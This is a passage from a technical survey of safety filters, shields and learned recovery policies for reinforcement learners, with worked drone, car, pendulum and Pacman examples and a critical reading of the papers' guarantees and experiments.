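The argument fails if the system isn't where the plan predicted. To leave room for errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the safety limits for the later steps of each plan. They prove that the filter then keeps the system safe with a chosen probability, as long as the model's errors are small enough. In their simulated test, a learner had to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. By the end of a 20-step plan, the limits were about 38 percent tighter than the real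 ones.

The terminal set in this test lay around the hanging position, so the pendulum could rise only while the filter had a way to bring it back down. After eight attempts totaling 30 seconds, the learner had swung it upright without breaking the limits. The same learner broke them when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

However, the margins don't cover every error. In their later paper *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the system back to states from which the filter can plan again.

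The length of the plan also limits what the filter can allow. If the terminal set contains only states in which the car is stopped, and plans last one second, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² can stop in time only from 5 m/s or less. The filter would have to hold the car to that speed even on an empty road. Longer plans allow higher speeds but take longer to compute.

### Simulating one fallback

Searching for a plan at every step can be too slow for complex machines. Choosing a single fallback in advance and simulating it takes less computation. Kim and colleagues compare three filters that do this.

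*Model predictive shielding* uses the Simplex test that simulates one step of the learner's action and then the fallback. *Gatekeeper* simulates the learner for various lengths of time before the fallback takes over, and commits to the safe plan that runs the learner longest. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) proves that checking such a plan over a limited time is enough to guarantee safety forever, because the fallback can hold the system in the terminal set once the system reaches it. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) explains that if gatekeeper later finds no new safe plan, it keeps following the old one.

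Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper can behave differently when a car approaches a level crossing. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and must never stop on the tracks, which begin 10.5 m ahead and are 8 m wide. Its fallback is to brake, and it needs 10 m to stop. If it drives on for one more step of 0.1 s and then brakes, it stops half a metre onto the tracks, so model predictive shielding brakes immediately. Gatekeeper lets the car drive on, because it finds that braking after 0.9 s would stop the car half a metre beyond the tracks. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learner act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others.

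The extra freedom depends on knowing what the learner will do for the next 0.9 s. A learner that explores by choosing each action at random would therefore have to fix its next nine actions in advance, whereas model predictive shielding requires only the next action.

The third filter, the *backup control barrier function*, adjusts the learner's action instead of replacing it. Its *h* is the smallest safety margin along the fallback's simulated path. The fallback therefore determines which states count as safe, but the filter never has to run it.

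### What one fallback leaves out

A filter that simulates a single fallback can certify only the states from which that fallback keeps the system safe. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, and its fallback is to brake in a straight line at 5 m/s², which takes 40 m. If it could instead accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it would move 2 m to the side in about 0.9 s, while travelling 18 m forward. If 2 m is enough to clear the obstacle, the car can still avoid it from any distance between 18 m and 40 m. The filter still takes over at about 40 m, because its simulation doesn't include steering. A reachability computation that included steering would certify these states, and so would a predictive filter with long enough plans.

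Reachability certifies the whole maximal set, apart from grid errors. A barrier filter certifies whatever set its *h* describes, which may be all of the maximal set or a small part of it. A predictive filter certifies the states from which some plan of the allowed length reaches the terminal set. If the filter simulates only a single fallback, that fallback must itself reach the terminal set, so the certified region is usually even smaller.

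Engineers can enlarge the region by improving the fallback, enlarging the terminal set or simulating for longer. In the spring example from the Simplex designs, an object at *x* = 0.9 moving inwards at 0.9 has a Lyapunov value of 1.7, so a monitor that requires at most 1 would reject it. But if we simulate the fallback from there, the object overshoots the centre by only about 0.27 and then settles without leaving the limits. The region where the Lyapunov value is at most 1 can serve as the terminal set, and simulation adds the states that lead into it.

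### Replacing the grid with a neural network

A neural network can approximate *V* without a grid, which removes the limit of six variables. A network trained with a penalty for each crash learns only from crashes, and learns slowly. Training with the reachability recursion works better because the margin *g* also distinguishes a near miss from a wide one. Some methods train a second network at the same time to choose the opponent's actions. Hsu and colleagues show one such filter keeping a four-legged robot on its feet when a person kicks it.

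Oh and colleagues list applications of learned safety values in robotic walking and manipulation, air traffic control and high-speed car racing. Many of these systems are far too large for a grid. Using a network instead gives up the safety guarantee. If the network gives a value of 0.1 to a state whose true value is −0.1, the filter will let the learner enter a state where failure is unavoidable. Researchers can bound the probability of failure statistically, but only if the conditions in use come from the same distribution as those in training.

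Training data can also limit what the network learns. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns a barrier function from recordings alone. The recursion needs the best action in each state, but the recordings show only the actions that someone took. If training treats the recorded action as the only choice, the network learns which states the recorded behaviour could survive, which is again the problem of a single fallback. Training over every action instead requires estimates of what would happen after actions that nobody tried.

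The method gives more weight to the best outcomes in the recordings without evaluating untried actions. In the paper's tests, it led to substantially fewer safety violations than earlier methods. The proof of safety assumes that the network has learned the function without error, so it doesn't cover the trained filter.

One way to recover a guarantee is to use the network as the fallback and monitor safety by simulation. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that compute every state the system could reach under a learned fallback, given the assumed disturbances, and accept an action only if all paths end safely in the terminal set. As in Black-Box Simplex, a poor fallback only makes the filter block more actions. The computation overestimates the range of possible states, which makes the filter more cautious than necessary. It still requires a model of the system and correct limits on the disturbances.

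## Shields computed from a transition model

If a system has a finite number of states, engineers can find exactly which ones are recoverable. A computer starts from the failure states and works backwards through a model that lists the possible transitions until it has classified every state. A *shield* is a monitor built on such a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that most later shields extend.

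### From a safety rule to a game

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner tries to save energy without knowing beforehand how energy use depends on the water level.

Engineers first write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "in the next step". The valve rule becomes "always, if the valve is open now and closed in the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that", plus a matching rule for opening. An algorithm then turns the rules into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads what happens at each step and enters an error state when a step breaks a rule. The automaton keeps track of how long the valve has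 been open, because the water level alone doesn't show whether the valve may close.

A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes how the water level can change under each valve setting. It contains no rewards or probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, but it must include every change in water level that the real tank might produce.

The computer combines the two automata into a game. The environment chooses the next water level from those the abstraction permits, and the controller chooses the valve setting. The controller loses if a rule is ever broken. The *winning region* contains every state from which the controller can avoid ever losing, so it is the set of recoverable states in this model. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state lies in the winning region.

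The tank's game has 602 states. Its shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain after the valve closes.

### Solving the game on five cells

To see how the computer finds the winning region, suppose a drone is in a street of five cells, numbered from west to east, with a wall just beyond cell 5. At each step the drone can fly one cell west, hover, or fly one cell east, except that it can't fly west from cell 1. A gust may then push it east by up to one cell if it started the step in cells 1 to 3, or by up to two cells if it started in cell 4 or 5.

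The computation begins with all five cells and repeatedly removes any cell where every action could take the drone out of the remaining set:

1. From cell 5, even flying west is not enough, because a gust of two cells would carry the drone from cell 4 into the wall. The computer removes cell 5.
2. From cell 4, flying west could leave the drone in cell 5, which is no longer in the set. The computer removes cell 4.
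3. From cell 3, flying west leaves the drone in cell 3 at worst. From cells 1 and 2, hovering is safe. The computer removes nothing, so it stops.

The winning region is cells 1 to 3. The shield allows hovering or moving east in cell 1, hovering or moving west in cell 2, and only moving west in cell 3. Each round either removes a state or ends the computation, so the computation always finishes if the number of states is finite.

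Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, given the same abstraction, no shield could allow more actions and still guarantee safety. If the shield blocks an action, the environment could force a violation after it. We can construct a Markov decision process that fits the abstraction and gives positive probability to every environment move used to force that violation. In this process, the action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. Since the abstraction doesn't rule this process out, any shield that guarantees safety must block the action.

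The guarantee holds only if the abstraction includes everything that can happen. If the environment does something outside the abstraction, this counts as a win for the controller in the game, and the shield stops restricting the learner.

### Shielding before or after the learner chooses

A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions, and the learner picks one. For the drone in cell 2 of the street, the list would be west and hover. A *post-posed* shield lets the learner propose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. If the drone proposes east, the shield makes it hover or fly west.

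A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a different list of actions in each state. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with a controller that has finished training, but the action it substitutes may earn little reward. To reduce this risk, Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In one of their grid tests, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best route.

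Both arrangements let the learner choose among all the safe actions, whereas Simplex hands control to one particular fallback when it rejects the learner's action. In either arrangement, engineers usually have to keep the shield on after training.

In four sets of experiments, the shielded learners performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. In a simple driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took about two seconds or less to compute.

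### Allowing a small risk

Because the game ignores probabilities, one rare gust that could blow the drone from any cell into the wall would leave the winning region empty. A *probabilistic shield* keeps the probabilities in the model and allows actions whose risk is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action *a* in state *s* as

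risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *m*(*s*′)

The sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. *P* is the probability of reaching each one, and *m* is the lowest failure probability any policy could achieve from that state. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

Computing these risks for every state in advance can take hours. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues compute them during operation, and only for upcoming decisions (*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. While the learner's snake travels along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each option at the next junction, using a model of how the opponent behaves.

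The online shield took less than a second to look up to 17 steps ahead, even in the slowest case. An earlier shield for a similar problem looked 10 steps ahead and took about six hours to compute in advance. With the online shield, a simple learner won 96 games out of 100, compared with 54 for one trained and tested without a shield.

Computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit for it, so the system must be able to wait for the result. The shield also does not account for dangers beyond its horizon, so it can let the snake into a position where every option is risky.

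### Why a threshold is not enough

Suppose a drone can make each delivery by a risk-free detour or by a shortcut with a 5 percent chance of a crash, and the shield allows a crash risk of up to 5 percent. The shield allows the shortcut because it computes the risk as if the drone will take the detour on every later delivery. It computes the risk the same way at each delivery, so it allows the shortcut every time. If the drone takes the shortcut 20 times, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

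The shield does not track the risk the drone has already taken. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which updates its shield while the agent learns, leaves out past risk to keep the computation manageable. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that standard threshold shields do not provide a safety guarantee for the run as a whole.

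Remembering past risk doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the drone makes a single delivery, the shortcut now has a 10 percent chance of a crash, and the overall limit is 5 percent. The wind is equally likely to come from the east or the west. A drone that takes the shortcut only in an east wind, or only in a west wind, has an overall risk of 5 percent, which is within the limit. A drone that always takes it has a risk of 10 percent, which is over the limit.

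If the wind is from the east and the drone proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information about whether this drone would also take it in a west wind. Allowing the shortcut in both winds would break the limit, but blocking it in either one would interfere with a safe drone. Heck and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that makes every learner safe and never interferes with a safe one. When the limit is zero, the game-based shield meets both requirements.

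They describe several compromises. An *optimistic* shield is computed by assuming that the drone would have behaved as safely as possible in the other wind, so it allows the shortcut in both winds. A *pessimistic* shield is computed by assuming the worst, so it blocks the shortcut in both. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed no more than the game-based one.

Another approach starts with a strict shield and grants permissions one at a time, checking after each that even the most dangerous learner would stay within the limit. If this shield first permits the shortcut in an east wind, it can't later permit it in a west wind. It must also wait until an episode ends before using a new permission. Otherwise it could grant the shortcut in whichever wind was blowing, and the overall risk would again be 10 percent.

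### Carrying a budget from step to step

A learner can avoid this conflict by declaring in advance how it will divide the permitted risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a *violation budget* to each state, which is the probability of failure still permitted from that point on. Along with each action, the learner chooses a budget for every state that might come next. The choice must meet two conditions:

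- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no higher than the current budget.
- No state receives a budget below the lowest failure probability achievable from it. A failure state therefore always has a budget of 1.

In the wind example, the drone starts with 5 percent. It can assign 10 percent to an east wind and nothing to a west wind, or the reverse, but not 10 percent to both. Either of the safe drones can therefore follow its own policy.

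The budget also limits repeated risks. Suppose the limit for all deliveries together is 10 percent, and each shortcut again has a 5 percent chance of a crash. If *b* is the budget left after surviving the first shortcut, then

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × *b* ≤ 0.10

so *b* can be at most 5.26 percent. That is enough for a second shortcut, which leaves about 0.28 percent. A third would exceed the budget, so the drone must take the detour from then on, apart from a very occasional shortcut chosen at random. The two shortcuts have a combined risk of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent.

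Safety follows from the two conditions. The average budget over all possible runs never rises above its starting value of 10 percent, and every failed run has a budget of 100 percent. At most 10 percent of runs can therefore fail, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 10 percent.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under an exact shield is the best of all safe policies. In their tests, the shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training. It generally learned a little more slowly than an unshielded learner, and much more slowly where the direct route crossed lava and it had to go around it.

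The method requires the true probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions. Other designs combine a risk budget with a fallback learned from data. *ProSh* (2025) needs no transition model but depends on how accurately it estimates the fallback's risk. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step a share of the total permitted risk.

### When the probabilities are only estimates

Suppose the shortcut really has an 8 percent chance of a crash, but test flights gave an estimate of 5 percent. A shield that relies on this estimate would again permit two shortcuts, with a true combined risk of about 15 percent.

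Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. They compute the ranges from samples collected before the learner starts. If 100 test flights produce no crashes, the estimated crash probability is zero, but a standard 95 percent range extends to 3.6 percent. All the ranges must also be correct at once. For a model with 1,000 transitions, a simple way to get 95 percent confidence overall is to allow each range a 0.005 percent chance of error. The upper end for the 100 flights then rises to about 10 percent, and bringing it below 1 percent would take more than 1,000 flights without a crash.

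No number of flights can prove that a transition is impossible, and over a long run even a tiny risk at each step adds up. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineers know which transitions are possible or that they know a minimum probability for every possible transition. Under the second assumption, enough samples can rule out transitions that never appeared.

The shield then needs an upper bound β on the failure probability from each state, supposing that the controller acts as safely as possible and an opponent picks the worst probabilities within the ranges. For failure states, β is 1. For the others, the computation repeatedly applies the *worst-case Bellman operator*:

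(*B*β)(*s*) = minₐ max_μ Σ μ(*s*′) β(*s*′)

For each action *a*, the opponent picks the transition probabilities μ that make failure most likely, and the controller then picks the action with the lowest worst-case failure probability. Any β that the operator doesn't increase in any state is a valid upper bound, so the computation needn't be exact. If the bound at the starting state is above the permitted risk, the method can't build a shield from that bound.

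The budget condition also changes. The learner chooses an action *a* and a budget *v*(*s*′) for each next state, possibly at random, and the shield requires

average over the learner's choices of [ max_μ Σ μ(*s*′) *v*(*s*′) ] ≤ current budget

No budget may be below β. Suppose the shortcut's crash probability lies between 3 and 8 percent and the drone has a budget of 10 percent. In the worst case, taking one shortcut leaves a budget of (0.10 − 0.08)/0.92, or about 2.2 percent. The drone then can't take a second shortcut with certainty, but it may take one with a probability of up to 27 percent, because 0.27 × 0.08 is just under 0.022.

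If the true crash probability is 5 percent, this shield is stricter than necessary, because two shortcuts would have been within the limit. More data would lower the upper end of the range, and once it falls to 5.1 percent, the shield permits both.

### Safe and least restrictive, for the uncertain model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their robust shield allows is safe for all models within the ranges. The reasoning is the same as before, except that the average budget can't rise even under the worst probabilities in the ranges. The guarantee also holds for the real system if the true model is within the ranges, which has a probability of at least 95 percent in their experiments.

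They also prove the converse, that the shield allows every policy that is safe for all these models. In outline, we take such a policy and set the budget at each point to the policy's worst-case failure probability from there on. These budgets meet the shield's condition, because the worst-case failure probability now is the worst-case average of the failure probabilities one step later. The result is exact if β is exact. Otherwise the shield may reduce the reward, but the loss shrinks as β becomes more accurate.

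Despite this second result, the shield may be more restrictive than the real system requires, because a policy that is safe in reality can be unsafe for another model within the ranges. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the resulting loss of reward and show that it disappears as the ranges narrow. However, for rewards without a discount factor, the bound contains a constant whose general formula grows exponentially with the number of states, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for a large model with limited data.

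Their experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and the game Pacman. They compared robust shields with a shield built from the true probabilities and one built from point estimates, using up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the safety requirement whenever they could be built. With few samples they earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pacman the ranges were at first too wide to build a shield. With more samples, their rewards approached those of the shield built from the true probabilities. The point-estimate shield often earned more reward but frequently broke the safety requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate.

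These tests are better evidence for the comparison between the two kinds of shield than for the exact safety levels. Four of the six tasks allowed a failure probability of 50 percent. The standard Pacman task allowed 5 percent, but each evaluation had only 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds, and one failure in 15 episodes is a rate of 6.7 percent. The evidence that the robust shield meets such a strict limit comes mainly from the proof.

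### What the shields need, and how large the models are

| Shield | Needed in advance | Largest model described |
|---|---|---|
| Game-based | Every transition that might happen | 602 game states for the water tank |
| Online | The map and the opponent's probabilities | Up to 29 steps ahead in Snake |
| Budget with known probabilities | Exact probabilities of safety-relevant transitions | About 100,000 states |
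| Robust budget | Samples of every action in every state, plus the possible transitions or a minimum probability | 4,950 states |

These sizes are for models that leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, the Pacman map in the robust experiments has 28 free cells, each of which may contain a coin, so there are up to 2²⁸ (about 270 million) arrangements of coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost. Coins affect the reward but not whether the ghost catches Pacman, so the model omits them and has only 4,624 states.

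Finding such a simplification can take considerable expertise. Pranger and Könighofer automate it for their own family of grid worlds, but for other environments users must write the model themselves. Pranger and Könighofer's software also analyses states individually, which limits it to small models.

Collecting the data for the robust shield may be harder than computing the shield. The media-streaming task has 1,040 states and two actions, so 20,000 samples for each state-action pair would total about 42 million. The samples must also include dangerous actions in dangerous states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected theirs in a simulator, where failures do no harm. Sampling the same way with a real drone would cause the crashes the shield is supposed to prevent.

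## Recovery policies learned from data

A shield needs a model of the system, or at least a simulator to sample from. When engineers have neither, a program can learn a fallback, called a *recovery policy*, from experience, much as the learner learns its task. The monitor then usually relies on a *safety critic*, a function that estimates from past data how likely a failure is after an action in a given state. The recovery policy and the safety critic can both be wrong, especially when they have been trained on little data.

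### Learning to undo

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to practise without a person putting everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, they trained two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return the system to its starting state.

Training the reset policy also produces an estimate of how well it would do after any action. If the policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this is an estimate of the probability that the reset will succeed. When the forward policy proposes an action whose estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over, and the forward policy's attempt ends without a penalty. If the reset policy fails too many times in a row, a person has to step in.

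In a simulated task of pushing a puck that can slide out of reach, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually reached the same reward. With a simulated runner on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and reached a higher reward.

Returning all the way to the start is often unnecessary. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a recovery policy that only has to lead the system back to nearby states with low risk. Their safety critic learns from the equation

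*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × γ × (average of *Q* at the next step)

Here *c* is 1 if state *s* is a failure and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor that gives later failures less weight. The recovery policy takes over when *Q* for the learner's action exceeds a threshold, and it is trained to choose actions with low *Q*.

After an override, the software records the outcome as if the learner's proposed action had caused it, so that the learner can connect its proposals with what follows them. Without this relabelling, the learner rarely completed a task that involved lifting one block without toppling others.

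Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their method's ratio of successes to failures during training was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks. On a real surgical robot steering around obstacles by camera, it was three times that of the next best method.

A low discount factor can make the critic's warnings come too late. In the maze task, γ was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.15. A collision that is certain to happen in two steps then has a *Q* of 0.5² = 0.25, but one three steps away has only 0.125, so even a perfect critic would not trigger the recovery policy until a certain collision was two steps away. The recovery policy was already in control in over 80 percent of the maze collisions. Either late warnings or a weak recovery policy could explain this. A higher γ gives earlier warnings, but too high a value made it hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

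### Comparing an action with the fallback

A fixed threshold causes another problem where the fallback is also unsafe. Suppose the drone is in a cell where the fallback crashes half the time. A monitor with a 15 percent limit would reject nearly everything the learner proposed and hand control to that fallback.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, instead override an action only if it is riskier than letting the fallback act now:

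*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, fallback's action) > η

SAILR starts with an existing fallback, which has to be safe only from the starting state. As it trains the learner, it can use the new data to improve its risk estimates. For the learner, each override ends the episode with a reward of −1. The best policy under these rules never triggers an override, so the aim is a learner that can eventually run without the monitor. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction of the unsafe training runs that standard methods had.

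The proof shows that, with accurate risk estimates, the failure probability during training is at most the fallback's own plus η/(1 − γ), where η is the tolerance. If γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 makes the second term 1, so the bound is uninformative, while a tolerance of 0.0005 adds at most 5 percentage points. Errors in the risk estimates add up in a similar way, and an error of 0.001 can raise the bound by about 20 percentage points.

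### Sharing out a total risk

*RECREG* combines a learned fallback with a limit on the total risk of a run. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy only to avoid failure. A late failure counts as much as an early one, so the backup isn't short-sighted in the way the maze critic was. At step *t*, the monitor allows an action if

probability of failure (take the action, then follow the backup) < εₜ

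The shares ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … must sum to at most ε, the total permitted risk. If the estimate is too high, the backup acts instead.

The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of the mixture of learner and recovery policy. The critic can therefore reject an action because the learner might do something dangerous later, even if the recovery policy could keep the system safe. *RECREG* avoids this by considering only what the recovery policy would do, as the Simplex test does.

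For an episode of 400 steps and a total risk of 5 percent, equal shares would be 0.0125 percent each. For an endless run, the shares can shrink according to εₜ = 6ε/(π²(*t* + 1)²). The learner's first action may then carry a risk of about 3 percent, and its tenth only 0.03 percent. Fixed shares waste any risk the learner doesn't use. Another version subtracts only each step's immediate risk and carries the rest forward, which is closer to the violation budget in model-based shields.

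The main theorem states that if the backup alone would fail with probability below ε, the whole system fails with probability at most ε. The proof adds up the learner's shares of ε but leaves out the risk from any actions the backup takes before the learner first acts. Suppose ε is 5 percent, divided equally over two steps, and every move from the drone's starting cell has a 4 percent chance of a crash. The monitor rejects the learner's first action because 4 percent exceeds its 2.5 percent share, and the backup then takes the same 4 percent risk. If the learner's next action has a 2.4 percent risk, the total is 1 − 0.96 × 0.976, or about 6.3 percent. Adding the backup's own failure probability from the start to the sum of the shares gives a bound that covers this case. This bound is only slightly above ε when the backup is nearly always safe.

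### Known, estimated or no transition probabilities

How well the rule works depends on how accurately the failure probability is estimated. *RECREG* has three ways of estimating it, and in tests of all three on a small version of Pacman, the choice greatly affected the results. The permitted failure rate was 1 percent, and the highest possible reward was 1.

| Source of the estimate | When the guarantee applies | Failures in Pacman | Reward in Pacman |
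|---|---|---|---|
| Known transition probabilities | From the first step of training | 0.3% | 0.995 |
| Probabilities estimated from counts | After enough visits to every state-action pair | 1.6% | 0.063 |
| No model, risk learned directly | Only in the limit of endless data | 10.6% | 0.912 |

The learner was safe and successful when the probabilities were known. When they were estimated, it came close to the safety target but earned almost no reward. Without a model, it earned a good reward but failed ten times as often as permitted.

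The guarantee for estimated probabilities requires a number of visits to each state-action pair of the order of

(*H*/ε′)² × |*S*| × log(|*A*||*S*|/δ)

*H* is the number of steps the monitor looks ahead, ε′ is the permitted error in its estimate, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the estimates are wrong. One experiment used a grid with 400 states, five actions, *H* = 4, ε′ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.0001. For these values, the formula in the proof gives about 38 billion visits to each of the 2,000 state-action pairs, which would take more than 2,000 years at the software's speed of about 1,000 steps per second.

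The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem about learning with realistic amounts of data. The model-free mode met the safety target listed in the results table on five of nine small tasks. On three others it reached about 98 percent against a listed target of 99 percent, though the description of those environments gives a target of 97.5 percent. These results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out earlier failures.

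For larger problems, *RECREG* uses a neural network that predicts how the environment will develop. Before each action, it simulates 512 possible continuations, 30 or 50 steps long, and counts the failures. The limit in these tests was 1 percent at every step. In the submarine game Seaquest, where an episode can last 27,000 steps, these limits add up to far more than 100 percent, so the guarantee on total risk doesn't apply.

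One Seaquest rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. With a shield, the violation rate fell from 0.179 to 0.025 percent, and the average score rose from 2,440 to 2,700. For another rule, about oxygen, enemies and divers, the violation rate fell only from 0.053 to 0.044 percent, a difference that could be due to chance over five runs.

In three simulated driving tasks with camera images, the shield cut violations by about 90 percent or more, but reward fell by 22 to 62 percent. These shields greatly reduced failures in most of the tests, but they provide far less certainty than a verified fallback.

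### A bound that depends on the critic's error

*ProSh* limits the expected cost of an episode instead of the probability of failure. Its monitor evaluates the learner's whole probability distribution over actions, not just the action drawn from it. Suppose the remaining budget is 10, the learner's actions have an average estimated cost of 12, and the backup's action has an estimated cost of 4. Ignoring discounting, the monitor mixes in the backup's action with 25 percent probability, because 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10.

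The backup and its critic both learn during training. If Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, the expected cost is at most

starting budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

This holds at every stage of training, but the bound may be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 10, an error of 0.1 raises the bound to 30. Δ is the largest error anywhere, so one rarely seen state can make it large even if the critic is accurate in familiar states. The error disappears in small problems if the learner explores every action enough, and in some idealised neural-network settings.

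In tests on six simulated robot tasks, *ProSh* stayed within the cost limit throughout training in two and after a short initial period in two more. In the other two, which involved driving to a goal around hazards, it sometimes exceeded the limit but was safer than every other method except PPO-Saute, which stayed within the limit but earned very little reward. Each result comes from only three training runs.

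### Learning about danger without meeting it

A recovery policy learns about danger from dangerous experience, so it protects least early in training, when the learner also behaves worst. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that their method can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

Until then, the monitor's behaviour depends on what an untrained estimate means. In *Leave No Trace*, an estimate of zero means the reset has no chance of success, so the monitor blocks the action. In *RECREG*, zero means the backup has no chance of failure, and the convergence proof starts the backup's table with zeros everywhere. The table therefore rates every action as equally safe until failures correct it.

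Eysenbach and colleagues compared pessimistic and optimistic monitors by training several networks to estimate the same value. A pessimistic monitor overrides the learner if any network's estimate falls below a threshold, and an optimistic one does so only if all the estimates do. In a small grid, the learner explored efficiently only with the optimistic monitor. With the pessimistic one, it failed to solve the task when the threshold was high. In larger simulated tasks, the choice of monitor made little difference, perhaps because what the networks learned in one state carried over to similar ones.

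One solution is to collect the failures beforehand, under supervision. For the block-lifting task, Thananjeyan and colleagues pretrained their critic on 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which involved a failure. The method did much worse without this pretraining, while switching off further updates to the critic during training did much less harm. Most of the protection in that task therefore came from the recorded data. As few as 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance.

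But someone has to cause the recorded failures. For the surgical robot, the team repeatedly steered the arm towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained a violation. The reported ratios of successes to failures exclude these violations. Causing failures this way is reasonable when a supervised robot touches 3D-printed obstacles, but not when drones would crash. Recorded data can also omit some dangers. In the obstacle task on the real robot, every violation occurred while the recovery policy was inactive, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

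A simulator can supply any number of crashes without real damage. But the critic also learns the simulator's mistakes, and the bounds for SAILR and *ProSh* multiply an error in the critic by about 200 when γ is 0.99. *ProSh* suggests keeping a larger safety margin while the critic is inaccurate, which requires knowing how inaccurate it is, including in states with little data. The margin would use up a budget of 10 once the error reached 0.05.

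Learning from demonstrations of safe behaviour avoids the crashes altogether. The demonstrations can provide a fallback that works from the starting state, which is all that SAILR requires. SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) also starts from a safe prior policy. But safe demonstrations contain no failures, so they don't show how far the system can stray before it is in danger. A monitor can restrict the learner to behaviour close to the demonstrations, but if it allows more, it has to rely on risk estimates that haven't yet been tested against any failures.

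## Exploring inside a certified region that grows

A learner can move beyond what it knows to be safe without first failing if it can use measurements inside the safe region to bound the danger just outside it. It needs a safe place to start and an assumption about how quickly danger can increase from one option to the next. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. One of its applications was electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad stimulation pattern could be painful. The algorithm starts from a pattern that doctors know to be tolerable and tries similar ones.

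### Certifying the neighbours

Suppose engineers are tuning one setting of a drone's controller in steps of 0.1. After each flight they compute a safety score, the drone's smallest clearance from any obstacle minus the clearance they require. A score below 0 is a failure. They know a setting of 1.0 is safe, and they assume the score changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting. This bound is called a *Lipschitz constant*.

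SafeOpt models the score with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth functions. The model predicts a mean score and a standard deviation for every setting from the flights so far. The standard deviation is small near settings the drone has flown often and large elsewhere. The upper and lower bounds are the mean plus and minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the mean at setting 1.0 is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.15 and the multiple is 2, the bounds are 0.6 and 1.2.

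A setting *x*′ joins the certified region if some setting *x* already in the region satisfies

ℓ(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

Here ℓ is the lower bound, *L* is the Lipschitz constant, *d* is the distance between the two settings and *h* is the safety limit, in this case 0. Since 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0, every setting within 0.3 of the first becomes certified. The drone may now use any setting from 0.7 to 1.3, although it has flown only at 1.0.

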